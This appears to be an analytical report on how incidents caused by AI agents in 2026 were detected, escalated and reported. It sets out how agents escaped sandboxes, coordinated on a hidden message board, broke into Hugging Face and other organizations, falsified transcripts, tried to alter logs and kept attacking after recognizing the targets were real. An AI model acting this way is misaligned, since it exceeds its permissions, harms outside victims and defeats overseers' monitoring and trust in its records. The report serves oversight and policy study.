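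Since July, OpenAI has adopted a wider trigger for its own disclosures. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a September 16 framework in which the company says it will err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This suggests that a large developer can report more than the law requires, but OpenAI wrote the framework itself and can change it. Reuters also found that AI companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them.

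### Whether developers have to look

A duty to report incidents is weaker if the developer doesn't have to look for them. The US state laws address this mainly through the safety frameworks that large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must publish. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a developer to describe in detail how it handles "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The law doesn't specify what share of model activity the developer must monitor, how accurate the monitors must be or how long it must keep transcripts. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that the developer removed from its published safety documents.

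A developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise to monitor every internal evaluation would be enforceable, though a vague promise would be hard to break. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires little because it lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" as long as the company is honest about it and follows it.

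From 2028, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their internal controls and their compliance with the framework rules. An auditor could discover that a monitor described in the framework doesn't cover the evaluations it is supposed to. But the framework rules set no minimum level of monitoring. The audit requirement also doesn't extend to the separate section on incident reporting, so auditors don't have to search for unreported incidents.

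Illinois also relies on employees to notice problems. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who manage incident risks, and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer who thinks colleagues wrongly dismissed an alert could use this channel if the concern involves a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law.

The EU AI Act has firmer rules on records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organizations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 also requires those organizations to monitor the systems in use and tell the provider about serious incidents. The logs would make it possible to search later for missed incidents, but the logging articles don't require anyone to do so. The Act separately requires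 providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after sale.

These duties apply to a hiring tool but not to an internal test of a frontier model's hacking skills. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents, but sets no logging standard. The Code of Practice asks signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press and social media, and to make it easy for users and others to report them. These measures would help providers learn of harm that someone outside has already noticed.

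NIS2 comes closer to requiring companies to discover incidents, because it makes detection part of their security obligations. The EU's 2024 implementing rules require cloud providers and several other kinds of digital company to monitor and log activity on their networks. These rules could help a company find an intruder in its systems, but they were not written for monitoring AI transcripts.

In August, OpenAI proposed a more direct remedy by asking California to amend SB 53 to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would cover the kind of work the July agents were doing when they escaped. But OpenAI defines serious incidents as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information,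 which excludes an outsider's theft of OpenAI's own weights. The proposal also doesn't say how much activity the monitors must cover.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* said the legislative session was nearly over and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* later reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, but did not describe what was in them.

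### Filings and enforcement so far

A duty to monitor could also come from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If a court accepts that argument, a developer could be liable for inadequate monitoring even when an incident doesn't meet the definition in a reporting law.

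The case depends partly on what OpenAI promised, so it might do less to deter a company that made no promises about oversight. The public nuisance claim is broader because it concerns danger to the public. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The company also pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards it had produced since July.

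The penalties for breaking the reporting laws are modest. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California caps them at $1 million per violation. New York originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but has since cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has the same limits as New York, and its penalty clause names only large developers. For the smallest of these developers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

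No developer is publicly known to have filed a critical safety incident report under SB 53, but the reports are confidential, so some may have been filed. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a channel for submitting them. But at the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

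Cal OES's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. SB 53 requires Cal OES to anonymize and combine the information in the report, but does not require it to include how long each incident went undetected.

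## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, step by step

The July break-in has an unusually full public record. Hugging Face followed its first notice with a detailed technical timeline on July 27, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. OpenAI published its technical report in August. The same month, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Unless another source is named, the dates and times below come from OpenAI's report. All times are in UTC.

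### Six weeks of warnings, May 26 to July 7

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. They had no direct internet access but sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a store of software packages on its own servers. Many agents used the same login details. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had a file it needed. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. They could write there without exploiting a security flaw, so their messages may have looked like ordinary use of the service.

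On May 26, agents got onto the internet through Artifactory for the first time. The same day, other agents reached Hugging Face by a different route and created files there, using login tokens they had found exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not name the team or explain what it did next. In early July, almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board. The failure was in escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with the authority to act on it.

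On June 11, according to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training the model that later drove most of the break-in. This was 16 days after the team's observation, and the model could still reach Artifactory and read what earlier agents had left there. Closing the message board in May would have removed that opportunity, although agents might have found another way to communicate.

On June 26, agents in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created two accounts of their own. The next day, a security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks many possible network connections to see which are open. The on-call staff traced the sweep to ExploitGym and learned that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

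A port sweep is normal in a hacking evaluation, so the alert alone was weak evidence of an incident. The message board and the route through Artifactory were stronger evidence, because the evaluation was supposed to keep its agents apart. The staff knew these facts but did not recognize what they meant, and their findings did not reach the leaders who would deal with the next warning. On June 29, the agents gained a lasting ability to run commands inside Artifactory.

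OpenAI discovered the administrator-level compromise only because the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized account and software that allowed someone to run commands. By then, the agents had held administrator rights for nine days. A smaller or less disruptive group of agents might have kept those rights longer.

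Responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' login details. They had a rebuilt version online less than five and a half hours after OpenAI says it opened the incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on July 6 and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt version went online. OpenAI had fixed the flaw they used earlier, but they found another. On July 5, the responders understood that someone had compromised a server, but the leaders did not yet understand that groups of agents were working together to get around the controls. The leaders might have kept the evaluations paused longer if they had known what the on-call staff learned on June 27.

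### What OpenAI missed from July 8 to July 13

The agents also built a new message board on July 8. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours of the first message and sent over 1,000 messages. About 1,200 agents had taken part by the end of July 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

OpenAI's report mentions no alert between July 5 and July 19. The failure during those two weeks was in sensing: the incident left signals, but no monitor or person picked them up. For example, the message board was on OpenAI's own servers. On July 9, the company's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. A blocked attempt can be a useful warning only if it produces an alert.

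OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning, which contained further evidence. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. The agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, but the researchers could still follow the agents' actions. OpenAI says the monitors it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

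Checking even a small sample of transcripts might have been enough to detect the agents. By the earlier sampling formula, a monitor that checked 1 percent of sessions with a recall of 0.9 would have had about a 36 percent chance of flagging at least one of the first 50 agents. By the time 1,200 had joined, the monitor would almost certainly have flagged at least one if the sessions were independent, which is doubtful because the agents were copying one another.

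On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials online and posted them to the message board. At 04:38 on July 11, a Hugging Face server returned internal configuration data to an agent for the first time. Credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which run its public service, were on the message board by 05:04. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents were taking part in the attack by then, and that the attack accounted for some 60 percent of the messages and files on the board.

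OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on a single worker, a server that processes datasets, to having administrative access across several clusters. Hugging Face's timeline suggests it may have taken about half that time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the agents gained administrator access to several clusters at 22:43 on July 11, six hours and 36 minutes after OpenAI's time for the first command.

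The attack slowed early on the morning of July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers do not know why so many stopped at once, but it was apparently not because anyone at OpenAI had noticed the attack. Other runs continued into July 13, when agents also regained administrator rights over OpenAI's Artifactory. OpenAI did not notice that compromise for another six days.

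### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' message board or reasoning, and its evidence was spread across several systems. The company's technical timeline, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes having to correlate thousands of events that each carried little information. The successful actions were hidden among thousands that failed. SANS, a security training organization, similarly describes the agents' early probes as individually falling below the thresholds for escalation.

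Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from July 9 to July 13. By noze's daily figures, 7,677 of them, or 44 percent, took place on July 11. The total includes the agents' preparations on the compromised application at Modal, before they got into Hugging Face. They spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

In its July 16 notice, Hugging Face credited its AI triage system with finding the compromise. Later accounts are less favourable. According to noze's summary of the timeline, several security tools produced signals, but the alert was rated less severe than it should have been and the evidence was not connected during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system correlated the signals but failed to escalate the alert to the on-call team. The accounts disagree about how well the system connected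 the evidence, but they are consistent with a failure of escalation, in which the system detected something serious but did not get a person's attention.

July 11 was a Saturday. The agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face came at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut off network access. Someone had therefore recognized the intrusion within about 46 hours of the first command and about 58 hours of the first release of internal data. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

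The agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on Monday, more than 13 hours before their last recorded action. The company might have prevented this if the system had paged someone on Saturday night, or even on Sunday morning.

Hugging Face's investigators then had to establish what the agents had done. While stopping the intrusion, they had recovered some of the agents' own logs from the application at Modal, and they used these to match the agents' commands with records from Hugging Face's systems. Much of the material was encoded. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys that investigators recovered after working out the encoding.

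The investigators first tried commercial AI models, which refused to analyse the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and says the analysis took hours instead of days. The company does not say how much time it lost to the refusals.

### How the companies connected their investigations

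The only clue to the attacker's identity in Hugging Face's July 16 notice was that the agents appeared to use software built for security research. OpenAI already knew that agents in one of its own hacking evaluations had taken over Artifactory less than two weeks earlier. In hindsight, the two facts suggest a connection. But other organizations use similar software, and the notice listed no account names, server names or stolen credentials that OpenAI could have looked for in its records. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask about OpenAI's own data.

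OpenAI learned what had happened while investigating a different attack. At 12:03 on July 19, its monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests to the systems that manage identities and permissions. Agents in new evaluation runs were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of them used a different model from those in the Hugging Face break-in, and had regained administrator rights with keys that the earlier agents had left behind in the July 13 compromise, which OpenAI had missed.

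The alert concerned accounts used by software rather than people. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching such accounts for activity that looks like "a very fast, very tireless human". The method worked here, but the agents continued while staff investigated. At 14:43 the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

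The investigation led OpenAI to a customer's account at a company it calls Organization 1, which stores software files. The agents had found the account's login in a public archive and had been using the account to store stolen material. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

Three matches then connected the two investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after finding that an intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because some of those the agents used had been available online, where another attacker could have found them. An intruder unconnected with OpenAI would have been much less likely to leave traces of an internal OpenAI server.

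Hugging Face may therefore have had evidence of OpenAI's involvement before July 20. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name or whether the name was recognizably OpenAI's. If the July 16 notice had included that name and the storage account, OpenAI could have searched its records four days earlier. This would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but might have prevented the July 19 attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. A victim may have good reasons to withhold such details during an investigation, but it could share them privately with companies that run large numbers of agents.

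OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on July 20 and announced it publicly on July 21.

### How long each warning went unanswered

The table shows when each warning came relative to two events: the first command on a Hugging Face server, on July 11, and OpenAI's attribution of the break-in to its own agents, on July 20.

| Date | Signal | Days before the first command | Days until attribution | Step that failed |
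|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | 46 | 55 | Escalation |
| June 27 | A port-sweep alert leads staff to the evaluation | 14 | 23 | Recognition, then escalation |
| July 5 | An outage reveals the compromise of Artifactory | 6 | 15 | Recognition, in part |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access | 3 | 12 | Sensing |
| July 11 | Agents run their first command at Hugging Face | 0 | 9 | Sensing at OpenAI; escalation at Hugging Face |
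| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | – | 4 | Attribution |
| July 19 | An alert reports activity in OpenAI's identity systems | – | 1 | None after the alert |

The agents gained administrative access across clusters within 13 hours. Even the nine-day delay was more than 16 times as long, so a halt that waited for attribution could not have prevented the damage. But OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation as soon as it recognized that its agents had escaped their sandboxes.

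If OpenAI had received an alert at 16:07 on July 11, when the agents ran their first command, and had responded as quickly as it did on July 19, it would have begun stopping the evaluation five hours and 34 minutes later, at 21:41. That is more than seven hours before the end of the 13-hour period in OpenAI's account, but only about an hour before the agents gained administrator access in Hugging Face's account. Ending every run would have taken additional time, so by Hugging Face's timing the halt might still have come too late to prevent that access. It would have preceded the download of the source code by more than a day.

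However, an alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they had not done on June 27. The failures in May and June arguably mattered more than the lack of alerts in July, because staff still had weeks to prevent the break-in. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

A short pause might not have prevented the break-in, though. OpenAI paused its hacking evaluations after the July 5 discovery, and the agents were back on the internet within a day of the evaluations resuming. OpenAI would probably have had to stop the evaluations until it understood how the agents were cooperating, or run them in an environment with no shared services.

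### Where the accounts differ

Reuters published its account before OpenAI's technical report came out, and it relied mainly on unnamed sources. Two of them dated the escape attempt to around July 9. In OpenAI's chronology, the agents first reached the internet on May 26 and did so again on July 8. The sources may have known only about the July escape, or they may have been describing a particular agent.

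The accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. Reuters reported that employees spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, but Reuters could not establish why they had looked. OpenAI says the alert on July 19 prompted its investigation. Both accounts can be true if the alert led staff to check the logs. But if someone found clues on July 18, OpenAI's account leaves out an earlier signal.

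A more serious difference is that one source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of the models, while OpenAI's technical report describes no such event. If the source is right, some of OpenAI's monitors may have failed before the break-in for reasons the public chronology does not cover. Reuters could not establish whether those tests were connected to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

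The two companies' timelines also differ. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands with full administrator rights on the Modal application from 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 11:34, more than seven hours later. The companies worked from different and incomplete logs, so a calculation that depends on a margin of an hour or two is uncertain.

The evidence about what OpenAI's staff did is weaker than the evidence about what its agents did. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' messages and reasoning, but OpenAI's response was outside their remit, and they did not see its technical report before publication. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike as an adviser. The only public explanation of why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27 is one sentence from OpenAI.

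One case also can't show how long such incidents usually go unnoticed. The public knows about this one because the victim detected it and published a notice, and the agents were numerous and active enough to crash a server. An incident with a few quiet agents might have caused no outage and led to no victim report. Even in this case, the nine-day delay depended partly on luck. The agents had finished using the storage account for the Hugging Face attack by July 13, but OpenAI searched it only after other agents set off an alert on July 19.

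## Incidents found by searching old logs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar events. It soon found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations, beginning in April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

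Hugging Face had detected its own intruder. Anthropic's records show how long a break-in can stay hidden when the victim doesn't.

### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents came from capture-the-flag exercises supplied by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

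Anthropic began the search on Thursday, July 23, stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents on Friday. By then it had held records of the earliest break-in for 12 to 16 weeks, but it had lacked a reason to search them.

The logs contained clear evidence of the incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In each run, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package.

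Anthropic accepts that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It does not give the sample size. The three incidents involved six runs. By the earlier sampling formula, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 that checked 1 percent of runs would have had about a 5 percent chance of flagging at least one of the six. It would have had to check about 12 percent of runs to have an even chance.

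PyPI, the public registry for Python software, caught part of one attack before Anthropic did. Its security systems automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after Mythos 5 published it. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. PyPI did not learn from the removal that an AI model had made the package. Anthropic supplied that information only after its own search.

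Anthropic contacted the victims on July 27, three days after it identified the incidents, and told the public on July 30. Both intervals are short by the standards of the reporting laws, and almost all the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incidents.

### The incident that the first search missed

On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, months before the other three, in an exercise from the same partner.

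The first search missed the January run because it was not among the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, so reading those more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic had a large volume of transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly, so it chose the records with an agentic search, in which an AI agent works out where to look. That search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation.

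Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from the team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to hacking, training and other sources. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent), which Claude then reviewed. If people had spent half an hour on each, this review would have taken 4.6 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,300 people.

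The wider search covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts as the earlier one. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Someone preparing files for an outside reviewer had already found the fourth incident, which the earlier search missed. According to Anthropic, that discovery was the reason for widening the search, but SecurityWeek's headline, *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, credits the wider search with finding it.

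Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the wide search would have found unknown ones. A search with 70 percent recall would still have about a one in four chance of finding all four (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24), assuming each was equally hard to find. The test was also easier than a search for unknown incidents, because Anthropic designed the search after studying these cases.

Anthropic found the first three incidents in two days and the fourth by noticing that some files were missing from its list. A developer with a good inventory of its test runs could do much of this work at far lower cost than the wide search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that it is expensive for a company to learn of the incidents it has to report. That is true of the wide search, which few developers could afford to repeat.

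The September account also corrected the July one. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic says its wish to disclose promptly had limited the first analysis. This supports Arnold and Llerena's case for sending a short notice first and the details later.

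### OpenAI's wider review

OpenAI's search began with the Hugging Face break-in and then expanded. At the end of July, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. By October 2, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that the review covered roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data.

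The July figure of four victims covered a single incident, whereas the October figure of 100 came from a broad review of the activity of OpenAI's models, so the two figures don't show one incident growing. An organization that receives an alert has not necessarily suffered a break-in. In September, Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission, and judged this closer to spam than to hacking.

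OpenAI also keeps a public list of incidents, which had 19 entries by October, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report that draws on Fortune. Most of the incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI identified or published them months later. It had just added four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September.

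In one of the new cases, on June 26, a model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used the money in it to pay for something it needed. Its reasoning included a question about permission, followed by a suggestion that the funds might be abandoned. OpenAI identified the incident in September. In another case, a model copied 147,451 rows from non-public tables in an organization's internal system and did not tell its evaluators.

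A third case shows that an incident can go unrecognized even after a transcript has been checked. A model had downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site blocked its first request. Another AI model then graded the work, marking some answers right and others wrong, but it did not consistently flag the unauthorized access. Graders of this kind check whether a task succeeded, so their records are a poor substitute for searching the logs to see how the model did the task.

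The review also found unauthorized access to government systems. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* reports Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese's announcement that OpenAI agents had gained unauthorized access to the country's national health data portal in June. OpenAI also confirmed that agents had accessed US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commerce Department sites without permission.

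The reviews cover many kinds of event, so a total means little unless the company explains what it is counting. OpenAI's 19 listed cases, its 100 or more alerts and the 80 or more losses of control in California's complaint are counts of different things. One incident can affect several organizations, and an agent can stray from its task in a test without affecting any.

The date an incident becomes public can also be a misleading guide to when it was detected. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German wiki when Reuters reported it. The company said it had not disclosed the event because it resembled others it had already described. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay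 came before OpenAI detected the activity and how much came after.

### Discoveries by testers and other outsiders

Organizations that test models for developers found some incidents. OpenAI reports that on July 28 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered unauthorized activity by OpenAI models when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of the alert. Live monitoring of network traffic evidently caught the activity early enough for the institute to intervene.

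On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident in its own capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic had contacted Irregular two days earlier, and Irregular was investigating on its own, so Anthropic's log search may have led indirectly to the discovery at OpenAI. The Next Web mentions that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test. When several developers use the same test supplier, one developer's discovery gives the others a reason to search similar records.

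UK AISI had a different problem with Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. Establishing what the model had done took much longer than recognizing that something had gone wrong. UK AISI reported on August 4 that the model had taken unauthorized actions online. Anthropic published its review of the case 80 days later, on October 23, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The review found that the model had created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious software.

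Two smaller cases in the same timeline also took months to become public. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to invent and perform sample tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the message as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9. AI agents also made crude attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on May 28 and June 9. The research lab Transluce found these attempts and told the Canadian government about them on September 28. They resembled other activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

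### How long discovery took

The table compares the cases with enough public dates. The delay is a range when only the month is known, and an upper limit when only the announcement has a date.

| Event | Date of event | Discovery | Who discovered it | Victim told | Public told | Delay to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic | By September 9 | September 9 | 6 to 8 months |
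| Claude models break into three organizations | Earliest in April | July 24 | Anthropic | From July 27 | July 30 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before early September | – | – | Early September | Less than 16 weeks |
| Unidentified agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | By September 28 | Transluce | September 28 | September 28 | Up to 18 weeks |
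| OpenAI model spends a stranger's cryptocurrency | June 26 | September | OpenAI | – | October | 10 to 14 weeks |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 13 and July 20 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | July 20, by OpenAI | July 16 | 2 days for the victim; 9 days for OpenAI |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July 18 | By October 9 | Anthropic | – | October 9 | Up to 12 weeks |

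The Hugging Face break-in has by far the shortest known delay, at nine days, and is the only case in which the victim is known to have raised the alarm. Delays are therefore probably longer for less noticeable incidents, even though nine days seemed long in July.

These delays depend heavily on when someone decided to search. If OpenAI had announced its break-in a month later, Anthropic might have started searching a month later too, and every delay in its first batch would have been a month longer. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found, whose delays are still growing, so an average of the known cases would probably understate how long incidents go unnoticed.

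Regular searches would cap the detection delay for incidents that a search can find. If a developer searched all its new records every 30 days and each search took a day, it would find an incident after about 16 days on average and 31 at most. Searching every day would cut the average to about a day and a half. That might be soon enough to warn other possible victims, but not to stop an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

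### How reliable the records are

Anthropic discovered the January break-in in August, so it needed transcripts more than six months old. A developer that kept transcripts for only six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems, would have deleted all its January transcripts by the end of July.

On August 4, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, including records of other accounts and services the agents had used. The request came 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, too late to save any records that routine deletion had already removed.

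Records can also be incomplete from the start. Wijk and colleagues measured this for the July incident by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searching the transcripts of the agents' sessions for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, chance could move such an estimate by about six percentage points in either direction.

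Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which wiped the recent part of the record. Some transcripts also appeared to end early. The agents also communicated outside the main board, but OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorized messages they exchanged through Artifactory.

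The transcripts did not include the time of each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times within the limits of the investigation. The researchers estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To measure its detection delay, a developer needs to record when each action happened, not just when the session began and ended.

False material in logs is harder to allow for than missing material. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated check missed several cases the researchers knew about, including one by the agent that had started the main board. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, and they could not rule out subtler falsification, which would have been harder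 to detect.

Some agents also tried to change records. They could edit logs in their own working environments, but the researchers used a separate set of main transcripts and saw no successful attempt to alter those. They were less certain about the message board, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had regained administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers had no transcripts from after July 13, so they could not check whether agents had used those rights to remove messages.

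Incomplete records can also prevent a company from telling victims. Sözcü reports that OpenAI's agents took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside image-hosting sites. OpenAI had unlinked the images from users' accounts to protect privacy, so it could not identify the affected users or notify them individually.

### How well investigators can read them

OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded the question of how far the intruders had got. It could also remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data.

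The researchers' first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the known steps in the attack. Such a search tends to return what investigators already know about. After the researchers raised this problem, OpenAI eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, whether they mentioned the main message board. The researchers say the additional material led them to expand and revise their report significantly. As with Anthropic's missing transcripts, preparing data for outsiders exposed a gap in the original selection.

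The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, their analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

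The analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its work but were not confident they would have caught one. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The researchers spent about $400,000 of computing credits reading roughly 1,300 transcripts this closely, or about $300 each. At that rate, the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second pass would have cost around $2.8 billion. The comparison is rough, because the July transcripts were unusually long and the researchers analysed them repeatedly. But a search of millions of transcripts has to spend far less on each one, so it will miss things that a close reading would catch.

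### Why the counts are minimums

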